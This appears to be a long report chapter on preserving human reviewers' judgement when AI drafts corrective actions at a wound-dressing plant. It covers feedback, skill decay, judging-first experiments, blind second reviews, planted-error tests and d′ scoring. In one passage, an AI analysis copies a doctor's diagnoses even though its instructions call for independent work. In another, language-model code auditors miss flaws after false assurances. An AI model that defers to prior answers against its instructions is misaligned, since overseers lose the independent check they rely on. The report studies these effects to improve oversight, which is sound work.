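In the Berlin simulation, a correct repair took 60 seconds and the alarm stayed on if the diagnosis was wrong, so participants soon learned whether they had been right. A reviewer of corrective actions may wait months for the effectiveness check, by which time she has approved dozens of other proposals and forgotten why she accepted this one.

The reviewer may also draw the wrong lesson from the result. Suppose the plant retrains its operators in April, and in the same month a mechanic replaces a worn sealing jaw and the film supplier changes its recipe without telling the plant. If the leaks stop, the plant will record retraining as the fix, and the reviewer will be a little more inclined to approve retraining next time.

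A reviewer never finds out what would have happened if she had approved the proposals she rejected. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 proposals, 10 of them flawed, and each rejects six of the flawed ones. The first also rejects 9 sound proposals, and the second rejects 30. Each will later see four approved actions fail, so the second reviewer cannot tell from these results that she blocked 21 more sound proposals than the first. If the plant judges reviewers only by failures, it may encourage them to reject too many sound proposals, since a reviewer can reduce her failures by rejecting more of everything.

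### Making the feedback better

An effectiveness check can teach more if the reviewer records a prediction when she approves the action. The prediction needs to be specific enough to turn out wrong. Instead of "leaks will decrease", she could write that the leak rate will return to about 2 in 1,000 within two weeks while the line still runs the new film, and that a higher rate would mean the cause was something else. The result should then go to her by name, even if someone else signs off the check.

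The plant could also introduce a change in stages, retraining one shift two weeks before the other and testing every pouch in the meantime so that no leaking ones reach a hospital. If operators' settings are the cause, leaks should decrease only on the retrained shift. If leaks decrease on both shifts, something else probably changed. If they decrease on neither, the plant learns that the retraining didn't work after two weeks instead of six months. This is slower than retraining everybody at once, but it separates the effect of the retraining from anything that affects both shifts.

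Past cases provide faster feedback. A company can have experienced investigators review closed investigations and agree on the most likely cause and whether the action was adequate, then give reviewers the original files without the outcomes. Reviewers can read the experts' reasoning the same day they judge a case. They get the experts' answer whether they accept or reject the proposal, so they also learn when they have rejected an adequate one, which live work almost never reveals.

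The experts should use evidence that arrived after the original decision, such as a recurrence or a later trial of materials. They must not simply adopt the recorded conclusion, or reviewers will learn to say "operator error". They should also leave out cases on which they cannot agree, though this will exclude some of the hardest ones, and reviewers may come to expect clearer answers than real investigations provide.

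The argument for these methods is based on how people learn from timely results. The experiments on failure and accountability did not test these methods on quality auditors, so a company that adopts them should measure whether its reviewers improve.

### How much practice skill needs

A reviewer needs protection against both skill decay and complacency. Practice addresses skill decay more directly, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency.

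*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how trained skills decline when people stop using them. There was almost no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without use, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person would then perform about as well as someone at the 8th percentile at the end of training.

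That figure doesn't give a rate for reviewers because it averages many different tasks and describes people who stopped using a skill altogether, whereas someone who reads AI drafts every week still uses part of it. Like the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* linked greater mental demands and longer disuse to more decay, but this second meta-analysis described the decay on complex tasks as modest.

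There is also less evidence on long gaps between training and testing than the number of studies suggests. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people soon after training. It concerns skills with a physical component, so it cannot supply the missing evidence for people who read investigation files.

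Reviewers may not need real cases to practise on. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Deliberate practice means repeated work on a particular weakness, with feedback after each attempt. Gan and Gan caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases found in routine work. For example, practising on forty leaks may improve a reviewer's judgement of leaks but not of contaminated vials.

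### Fixed minimums in aviation and nuclear power

Gan and Gan summarise the minimum amounts of practice set by two American regulators. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, which comes to 56 or 60 hours. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

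Encouraging practice seems to work less well when nobody records how much of it happens. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. A quality manager who asks reviewers to keep practising will have the same problem unless someone records which cases the reviewers investigated without AI.

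But auditors can meet a minimum through the wrong activity, such as days spent approving AI drafts. The minimum has to cover the work that the software has taken over. The reactor rules are a better model than the pilots' landing rule because they combine hours with a yearly test and practice for rare events.

### What an auditor at the plant should still do without AI

The software can safely format the leak investigation report, retrieve old cases and draw the Ishikawa diagram. These tasks take time but involve little of the judgement that the plant needs to preserve. The auditor should still work out what changed and when, because that step exposed the flaw in the retraining draft.

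For a leak, the auditor first plots the leak rate by day, marks deliveries, maintenance and staff changes on the same chart, and writes down the two or three causes that fit. The auditor then names a test that would distinguish between these causes, such as the trial of the two films, and states what result would show that a remedy had worked. The auditor opens the AI's draft only after completing these steps. In an internal audit, someone else should approve the final action if the auditor helped to write it.

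A reasonable starting schedule would be one live case each quarter and one short past case each month. The quarterly interval is based on the rules for pilots and reactor operators, and the monthly one is a judgement. No study of auditors supports either number. A newcomer should do more live cases, and the plant should adjust the schedule if scores on unaided tests fall. The plant could also copy the reactor operators' rule for people who fall short by having an auditor who misses a quarter complete one case with an experienced colleague before approving anything alone.

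Auditors would get feedback on the live case from the staged trial and the effectiveness check, and on the past case from the experts' answer the same day. Some past cases should include AI drafts with different kinds of flaws, as in the Berlin training, along with sound drafts.

A rough estimate of the time required is 37 hours a year per auditor, or about 2% of a 1,700-hour working year. If a live case takes four extra hours and a past case takes 45 minutes, each auditor spends 25 hours a year on cases. Preparing twelve past cases might take two experts two hours each per case, which adds 48 hours and brings the total for four auditors to 148 hours.

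Rick Jaenisch estimates that AI saves one to four hours per deviation report. At that rate, the plant would need between 37 and 148 AI-drafted reports a year to recover the time this takes. A large drug maker would easily exceed that number. A small plant might not, but it could remove the names from past cases and share them with other sites or with its certifier's other clients.

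## Evidence on independent judgement and second reviews

Even if an auditor investigates one case a quarter before opening the AI's draft, reviewers will still see the AI's answer first in most cases. In everyday reviews, a company could have the reviewer commit to a likely cause before reading the AI's proposal, then compare the two. Experiments on this idea have produced conflicting results.

### Slowing people down before they accept

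Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", ways of making people think before they accept advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it was wrong about one meal in four because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

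Buçinca and colleagues compared three ways of presenting an AI suggestion with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. In the first, participants chose an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Version | Found the main source, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
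|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing methods | 57% | 27% |

The forcing methods reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But on meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people with no AI, and performance across all meals did not improve. Judging from the table, on meals the AI got right, people found the main source about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with a forcing method. So the forcing methods probably made people reject some good advice too.

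The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. A wait would be cheaper for a quality department, although reviewers could spend it on other work.

Participants found the forcing versions more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses review software based on its reviewers' preferences may get software that helps them catch fewer errors. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such designs better than consumers do.

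In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing helped people find the source of carbohydrate when the AI was wrong, whether their "need for cognition" (enjoyment of effortful thinking) was high or low. Success rose from 8% to 29% in the half of the sample with the higher need for cognition, and from 9% to 26% in the other half. Only the higher half became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. The difference between the halves was therefore smaller than the researchers suggest when they conclude that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition. If reviewers are similar, judging first might help most of them question a wrong cause but help fewer of them choose a good remedy.

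### When judging first backfires

A more recent experiment found the opposite effect. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict from grades and background data whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students. About half of the participants made their own prediction before they saw the AI's. They followed the AI's wrong predictions more often than participants who saw its predictions immediately, with odds about 1.6 times as high.

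Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had spent time on a first choice were more open to the AI's suggestion. The difference between the tasks may also matter. Someone who has studied the plate has seen the ingredient that the AI missed and can weigh it against the suggestion, whereas someone who disagrees with the AI about a table of grades has only a hunch, because the table contains no such fact. If this is right, judging first would help the reviewer at the dressing plant only if she opened the goods-in log before making her judgement, because she would easily abandon a guess based on the incident summary.

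Results with experts and in clinical decisions are also mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had made their own judgement first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases either before or after seeing an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who diagnosed first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

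The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors generally gained by adopting more of its advice. The trial had no planted errors and does not show whether judging before or after seeing the AI's analysis protects people better from bad advice. The trial's results do show that good advice can sometimes do harm. Among doctors who judged first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12.

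Committing to an answer can also make people less willing to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants. For each extra point of confidence participants had in their own answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer fell by 42%, after allowing for whether each answer was right. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice more when it is further from their first judgement, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it.

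A mistake that the reviewer and the AI share is harder to deal with, because comparing their answers cannot expose it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. A reviewer who blames the operators and then reads an AI draft with the same conclusion will probably feel more certain.

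These experiments were too short to establish whether judging first preserves skill. Judging first would at least give reviewers regular practice. It would also leave a dated record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer, which the company could later compare with the outcome. Spillner and colleagues recommend judging first mainly so that such comparisons can show how people's judgement complements the AI's.

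### Explanations that reviewers can check

An explanation helps people find errors when they can check it easily. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations on two tasks where checking is easier than solving: finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. Partial explanations, meant to make people work out the rest, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

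Explanations have helped less with less certain judgements. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people who were given an AI's recommendation predicted someone's income or risk of reoffending. Adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their over-reliance on the AI. One possible reason is that people skim explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants read them in less detail than the researchers had assumed.

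*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared two kinds of AI explanations for decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect either way. Pointing people to the evidence therefore seems safer than arguing for a conclusion, but it did not protect them from wrong advice.

At the dressing plant, the AI might explain its proposal by writing that inconsistent temperature settings are a well-documented cause of leaks and account for five of six earlier cases. The reviewer can confirm the five cases, but doing so gives her no evidence about the present leak. It would be more useful for the AI to write that operators' settings became more variable on 4 March and to link to the sealing machine's temperature log. If the log shows no change that day, she can reject the claim in a minute.

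Links to records would still not show what the AI left out, such as the new film. The plant could also require the software to list the records it did not search, so the reviewer knows where to look first.

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that checking an argument one step at a time could help on difficult tasks when the AI's advice was misleading, but that people who made their own mistakes at a step could then reject good advice. For example, a reviewer who misreads the staff rota might therefore dismiss a sound explanation.

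### A second reviewer who has not seen the first verdict

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In some, the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion, and in others the second reads without seeing it. Quality departments face the same choice when they send a corrective action for a second review.

The trial by Everett and colleagues gives some idea of how much a first opinion can influence a second, although the second opinion came from an AI. They compared 29 cases in which the AI had seen the doctor's answer with 29 in which it had not. The AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the answer and in 48% when it had, even though its instructions called for an independent analysis. The sample is small, and Everett and colleagues chose this comparison after the trial, but the difference is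 very large.

Human reviewers may be less suggestible than this, since people usually move only part of the way towards someone else's advice. But a senior colleague's signed approval may influence them more than a stranger's estimate, and a second reviewer who sees it also has a reason to check less. A blind review takes longer because the second reviewer cannot go straight to the disputed point. A company can keep most of the independence of a blind review and most of the speed of an open one by showing the earlier opinions only after the second reviewer has written down a judgement.

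Two reviewers who rely on the same AI summary are not independent, even if the second cannot see the first's verdict. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 of 100 flawed proposals. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 16. Now suppose the summary omits the decisive fact in 30 of the 100 cases, and both reviewers miss all of those. Each also misses 10 of the other 70, with one or two overlapping by chance. Both therefore miss about 31 flawed proposals, so the second reviewer catches about 9 of the 40 that the first missed, instead of 24.

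A second reviewer therefore needs the original records, but can still be asked a narrow question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers. The plant could ask a second reviewer only what changed on the sealing line in the week before the leaks began, without mentioning the AI's proposed cause.

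Second reviews produce more false alarms if either reviewer can block a proposal. Two independent reviewers who each reject 10% of sound proposals would together block 19% of them. Using the second reviewer to settle doubtful cases makes more sense than giving both reviewers a veto.

### AI that raises objections

An AI could be used to question an answer instead of proposing one. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss "reflection machines", which prompt the user to consider why the system made a recommendation, what it may have overlooked and whether another interpretation fits. They also discuss "defeaters", warnings that an output may be unreliable, which require the user to check other evidence before deciding.

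One objection is that a reflection machine can have blind spots of its own. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it gives people less to defer to because it produces questions rather than factual claims, but this is only partly convincing. If the questions cover operators, temperature and maintenance but not suppliers, the reviewer may assume that suppliers are not worth checking, which would itself be automation bias.

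Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical case for these tools but do not test them. Mayer-Negm's proposal to use language models as devil's advocates in CAPA is also untested. Researchers have, however, tested similar methods in other fields. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

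A larger test had less clear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five workplace writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

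People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than those who answered the "what if" questions but not significantly fewer than those who answered no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who examined assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly that people who answered no questions had. These results only weakly support their conclusion that questions about assumptions reduce over-reliance. Participants also rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although they performed worse with them.

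An AI may be more useful for raising alarms than for giving assurances. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to review for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having them verify each claim separately raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not significant.

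These auditors were language models, so the result applies most directly to a company that uses one AI to check another. A human reviewer can rule out a false objection by spending a few minutes with a log, but a false assurance may mean that nobody opens the log. Too many weak objections would still teach reviewers to ignore them. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors as a way forcing methods can worsen automation bias. The plant could limit its AI to two objections per draft and require it to name, for each one, a record that would settle it.

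A company should not treat filled-in answers as proof that reviewers are thinking. Fischer and Schraffenberger write in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way yet to measure how engaged people are when a machine assists them. Counting the planted errors that reviewers catch is a more direct test.

### Judging the leaking pouches first

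At the plant, the reviewer would begin with the leak figures, the goods-in log, the maintenance log and the staff rota. The software would hide its draft until she had entered a likely cause, her confidence in it and the record that best supports it. She might write "new film, fairly confident, first rolls used on 4 March". This step is much shorter than the full investigation she does each quarter without AI.

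The reviewer should also be able to enter "unresolved" before she reads the AI's draft. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy restored some of that willingness. A reviewer who has already recorded her doubt may find it easier to keep when she reads a confidently worded draft.

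The software then reveals the proposal to retrain the operators. The reviewer has to explain the difference by naming a fact that only one of the two causes accounts for. Here, that fact is the sudden jump on 4 March. To change her mind and accept the retraining, she would also need a fact, such as a temperature log showing the settings drifting from that day.

The plant should ask for the same amount of explanation whether the auditor accepts or rejects the draft. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that when people must justify only their departures from a system's recommendation, disagreeing becomes burdensome and they gradually stop challenging it. A form with one box for "accept" and a page of questions for "reject" would have that effect.

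If the records do not settle the difference, the case goes to a second reviewer, who receives the same records without the draft or the first reviewer's opinion. The second reviewer writes down a cause and then sees both. If the two reviewers still disagree, or agree but lack proof, the plant should run the trial of the old and new films, because sealing a few hundred pouches with each film gives stronger evidence than two reviewers agreeing that the film is the cause.

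### The time it takes and the cases that merit it

Judging first added little time in the experiments. Participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues took an average of 16.4 minutes when they judged first and 13.8 when they did not. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues took about one minute longer per case, or a minute and a half when the analysis excluded those who had not followed the instructions. But participants in both experiments had all their information in front of them. A reviewer who has to find three logs might need 20 extra minutes, and a second reviewer perhaps 45.

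If the plant receives 200 AI drafts a year and uses the procedure for 50 of them, the first judgements would take about 17 hours. If 10 cases remain unresolved and the plant also sends 5 on which the reviewer and the AI agreed, second reviews would add about 11 hours, for a total of 28. Using the procedure for all 200 drafts would take about 112 hours. The plant includes the 5 agreed cases because the procedure would otherwise miss any error that the reviewer and the AI share.

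Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing methods only where they are likely to improve the decision, and taking the AI's own uncertainty into account. Relying on that uncertainty could fail at the dressing plant, because the software had five matching cases in its archive and might have reported little uncertainty about the operators. It is better to choose cases where a wrong decision could harm a patient, where the problem has come back after an earlier corrective action, or where a material, supplier or machine is new. Proposals to retrain people should also be included, since they can close a case without changing anything on the line. A misprinted carton with an obvious cause can usually go through the ordinary review, but the plant should include a few such cases at random to check whether its rules miss any that matter.

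## Testing auditors with known errors

A quality manager checking whether reviewers can still judge AI proposals usually has only their approval rate, which is a poor measure of competence. Suppose 95 of every 100 proposals are sound. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95 times but catches none of the five flawed proposals. A reviewer who catches four of the five but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones is right only about 90 times. A company that ranks reviewers by how often they are right, or by how often they agree with the software, will therefore rank the one who reads nothing above the one who catches most of the flaws.

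### Cases with known answers

A fairer test needs cases whose answers the company already knows. Gan and Gan recommend cases that the reviewer has never seen and that others have judged independently. If real errors are too rare, the company can plant an error in a case that experts have verified.

At the dressing plant, each test case would contain the original records and a proposed corrective action. The reviewer would accept or reject the proposal and write down why, because someone could reject the retraining draft over a misspelt supplier's name without finding the flaw.

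Some reviewers should judge each case with the AI's summary, explanation and recommendation, and others should judge it from only the records and a bare statement of the proposal. The plant should assign the versions at random. Finding a cause is a separate skill from judging a proposal, so some files should contain no proposal.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used planted errors to test screeners. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

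One purpose is to make threats less rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely see a target become less inclined to report one, so their hits and false alarms both fall. A test in which half of the proposals are flawed will therefore overstate the share of flaws a reviewer would catch at work if only one proposal in twenty is flawed there. Frequent errors may also have inflated participants' scores in the experiments on wrong advice.

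Planting errors in everyday work might help reviewers catch more real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, adding 50 screens that always contained a target raised the share of the other targets that students found from 69% to 74%. The gain did not depend significantly on feedback, so the students had probably begun to expect targets more often.

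Chen and Howe were less successful with simulated breast scans. They planted enough targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read each scan. In their more realistic experiment, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and were about as good as before at telling images with targets from those without. This result is probably the better guide for corrective actions because the images included harmless lookalikes, as a reviewer's queue does, whereas the students in the letter searches almost never raised a false alarm. Planted errors in daily work may therefore make reviewers more willing to reject proposals without making them better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones. That could still be worthwhile where a missed flaw does far more harm than a false alarm.

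Artificial threats also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from one airport, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

Screeners at that airport found 88% of projected threats, which probably overstates how many real ones they would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap doesn't measure the overstatement, but it is a good reason not to treat a score on planted cases as the detection rate for real ones. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who score higher also do better on a separate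 certification test.

The most realistic flaws probably come from old corrective action proposals that were approved and then failed. If the plant has to write flaws itself, it should edit some of the sound proposals too. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to spot the editing.

The results are also of little use if nobody studies them. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported projection results over a six-year period. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, said they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends that could inform training.

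### Calculating d′

The sensitivity index is the difference between two transformed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. d′ measures how much more suspicious the average flawed proposal seems to the reviewer than the average sound one.

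Suppose a reviewer judges 100 flawed and 100 sound proposals without AI. She rejects 80 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones, so her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. A year later, she judges new cases and rejects 65 flawed proposals and 20 sound ones. Because z(65%) is 0.39, her d′ is now about 1.23.

If her false alarms had also fallen, from 20% to 10%, the second d′ would have been 1.67, almost the same as the first. She would have missed more flaws because she had become more willing to approve proposals, not because she had become worse at telling good ones from bad. A manager who looked only at her hit rate might have sent her for training she didn't need.

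However, d′ does not perfectly separate ability from readiness to reject. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked professional screeners to judge some bags as they would at work, and to clear others only if they recognised every object as harmless. The second instruction made 21 of the screeners readier to reject bags. Their hits on familiar weapons rose from 79% to 90% and their false alarms from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although nothing suggests they had become worse at the job.

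The trouble is that d′ assumes flawed and sound cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. Weapons probably vary more than harmless bags do, since some are obvious and others are very hard to see. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting an alternative that allows for this:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the sound cases divided by the spread of the flawed ones, and they suggest a value of 0.5 for X-ray images. In the example, dₐ falls from 1.60 to 1.02, so both measures point to a decline. The right value of s for corrective actions is unknown, but a company could estimate it by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict.

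### How many cases a test needs

The fall in the reviewer's d′ from 1.68 to 1.23 could be due to chance. For a rate p based on n cases, the variance of z(p) is approximately p(1 − p)/(nφ²), where φ is the height of the normal curve at z(p). Adding the variances for hits and false alarms gives d′ a standard error of about 0.20 in the first test and 0.19 in the second. The difference of 0.46 (before rounding) has a standard error of √(0.20² + 0.19²), or about 0.28. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 1.00, so we can't conclude from these tests that she got worse.

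With 400 cases of each kind in each test, the standard error would be about 0.14 and the interval would run from 0.18 to 0.73, which would be good evidence of a decline. But if each case took 15 minutes, the 800 cases in each test would take her 200 hours.

The calculation also assumes that every verdict is independent of the others. Ten cases based on the same leak would violate this assumption, because a reviewer who misreads the film records once will probably misread them every time. The two tests must also be independent of each other and equally hard. If the second set contained subtler flaws, d′ would fall even if the reviewers were as skilled as before. The plant can guard against this by dividing one pool of cases at random into two sets. Half of the reviewers would take the first set this year and the second next year, and the others would do the reverse.

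Testing a whole department is more practical than testing one person. If ten reviewers each judge 40 flawed and 40 sound cases, they produce 400 verdicts on flawed cases and 400 on sound ones, for 20 hours' work each. The plant can then calculate each reviewer's change in d′ and check how consistent the changes are across the ten. It should not treat the 800 verdicts as independent, because reviewers differ and several can misjudge the same misleading case.

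If false alarms are rare, adding sound cases reduces the standard error most. In Gan and Gan's example, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a single test of 100 flawed and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.25. Increasing only the number of sound cases to 400 cuts it to 0.16.

One past case a month, the practice schedule suggested earlier, gives far too few cases to score a reviewer. After a year, with six flawed and six sound cases, the standard error of d′ would be about 0.8. If the reviewer got all six flawed cases right, the formula would give an infinite d′, and the plant would have to adjust the counts. Monthly cases are useful for feedback, but managers should not use them to rank reviewers.

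### Deference, lost skill or a failing tool

When AI-aided reviews get worse, the cause may be the reviewers, the tool, or how they use it. Comparing the reviewers' scores with AI, their scores without it, and the AI's own scores on the same kinds of case can help tell these causes apart.

| Change over a year | Most likely explanation | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| Aided score falls; the other two hold steady | Reviewers defer more to the tool | Cases where the AI is wrong |
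| Unaided score falls; AI-only score holds steady | Reviewers have lost skill or make less effort without AI | Whether scores recover when reviewers must explain each verdict |
| AI-only score falls; unaided score holds steady | The tool has deteriorated, or the work has changed | New materials, suppliers and machines |

In the second row, the aided score may hardly change, because a good tool can make up for skill that reviewers have lost. A company that tests its staff only with the software on would miss the decline. It would also lack the unaided score it needs to work out how much skill to keep in reserve.

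In Gan and Gan's model, the square of the aided d′ should equal the sum of the squares of the reviewers' and the tool's separate d′ scores, if the two provide independent evidence and the reviewers use all of it. If reviewers score 1.68 alone and the tool scores 2.00 alone, the aided score should be √(1.68² + 2.00²), or about 2.61. If it is only 2.00, the reviewers are adding nothing to the tool's performance.

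That shortfall could mean that reviewers defer to the tool, or that they and the tool make the same mistakes. Cases where the tool is wrong help to distinguish the two. If unaided reviewers catch 60% of the flaws that the tool passes, and aided reviewers catch only 25% of the same flaws, the advice is leading people away from answers they could have reached. If both groups catch 25%, the reviewers and the tool share a blind spot. Some of the shortfall may also come from a tool that only passes or fails each proposal, since this gives reviewers less information than a graded score.

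A tool that drafts corrective actions needs a different AI-only test, because it does not pass or fail its own work. The plant can run the tool on files with agreed answers and count how often it proposes the right cause and an adequate remedy. These files must include recent work, because the plant's software might have scored as well as ever on leaks from before 4 March while its proposals for the new film were wrong.

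### Asking reviewers to explain themselves

A reviewer can reject a flawed proposal by luck, or approve a sound one without understanding it. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed a test that examines understanding directly, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They designed it for the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

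An independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the team responsible for it at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use software to find and display documents but not to produce answers. Every important aspect of the work must have at least one team member who can explain it. The auditor grades what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since, and the result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must hold back anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

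At the dressing plant, this would be a stricter version of having a manager question reviewers about a few approvals each quarter. If a reviewer had signed the retraining draft without opening the logs, the manager would probably find out by asking what changed on 4 March.

But a reviewer can understand a proposal and still miss its flaw. They might explain clearly how inconsistent temperature settings cause leaks, yet be wrong about what caused these ones. Bodkin and colleagues' proposed audit is also untried. They acknowledge that their grading criteria are immature, and that a run of passes in a pilot could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit is too easy. Including some work with a planted error would help to show which.

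Time is another obstacle. Their planned pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per audit. A leak investigation is much smaller than an AI research project, so the plant could use a shorter interview, but it would still have to choose its cases carefully.

Detecting a problem takes far fewer cases than measuring a change in d′. If a quarter of approvals would fail such an audit, auditing nine chosen at random gives at least a 90% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching that chance takes 45 audits. These figures assume failures are independent, so nine approvals by the same reviewer would be weaker evidence than nine by different people.

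### Keeping the tests safe and fair

An airport can put a fictional gun into the image of a real bag because the screener learns almost immediately that it isn't there. A fictional leak in the plant's quality records could do more damage. Someone might scrap good pouches because of it, and an inspector who found it later might doubt the genuine records. If it stayed in the archive, the software could use it as a precedent. The plant should keep planted cases in a separate database, even if reviewers see them in the same queue as real work. The system should block any action on a planted case and reveal the answer as soon as the reviewer has decided.

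Reviewers should know that the tests exist, but not which cases are planted. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

Punishing reviewers for poor scores would spoil the test, because fear might lead them to reject more proposals, good and bad alike, or to share the answers with each other. Bodkin and colleagues would bar the use of scores in disciplinary action or performance reviews, and would let staff appeal against a finding.

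GAO's *Aviation Security* describes how TSA managers at American airports check screeners' projection scores every month and send those who fall below a target for more training. Screeners can lose their jobs over a separate annual review, but only after failing a part of it two or three times. A quality department could copy this arrangement by giving auditors who score low on planted errors practice and having a second reviewer check their risky cases until they have taken another test.

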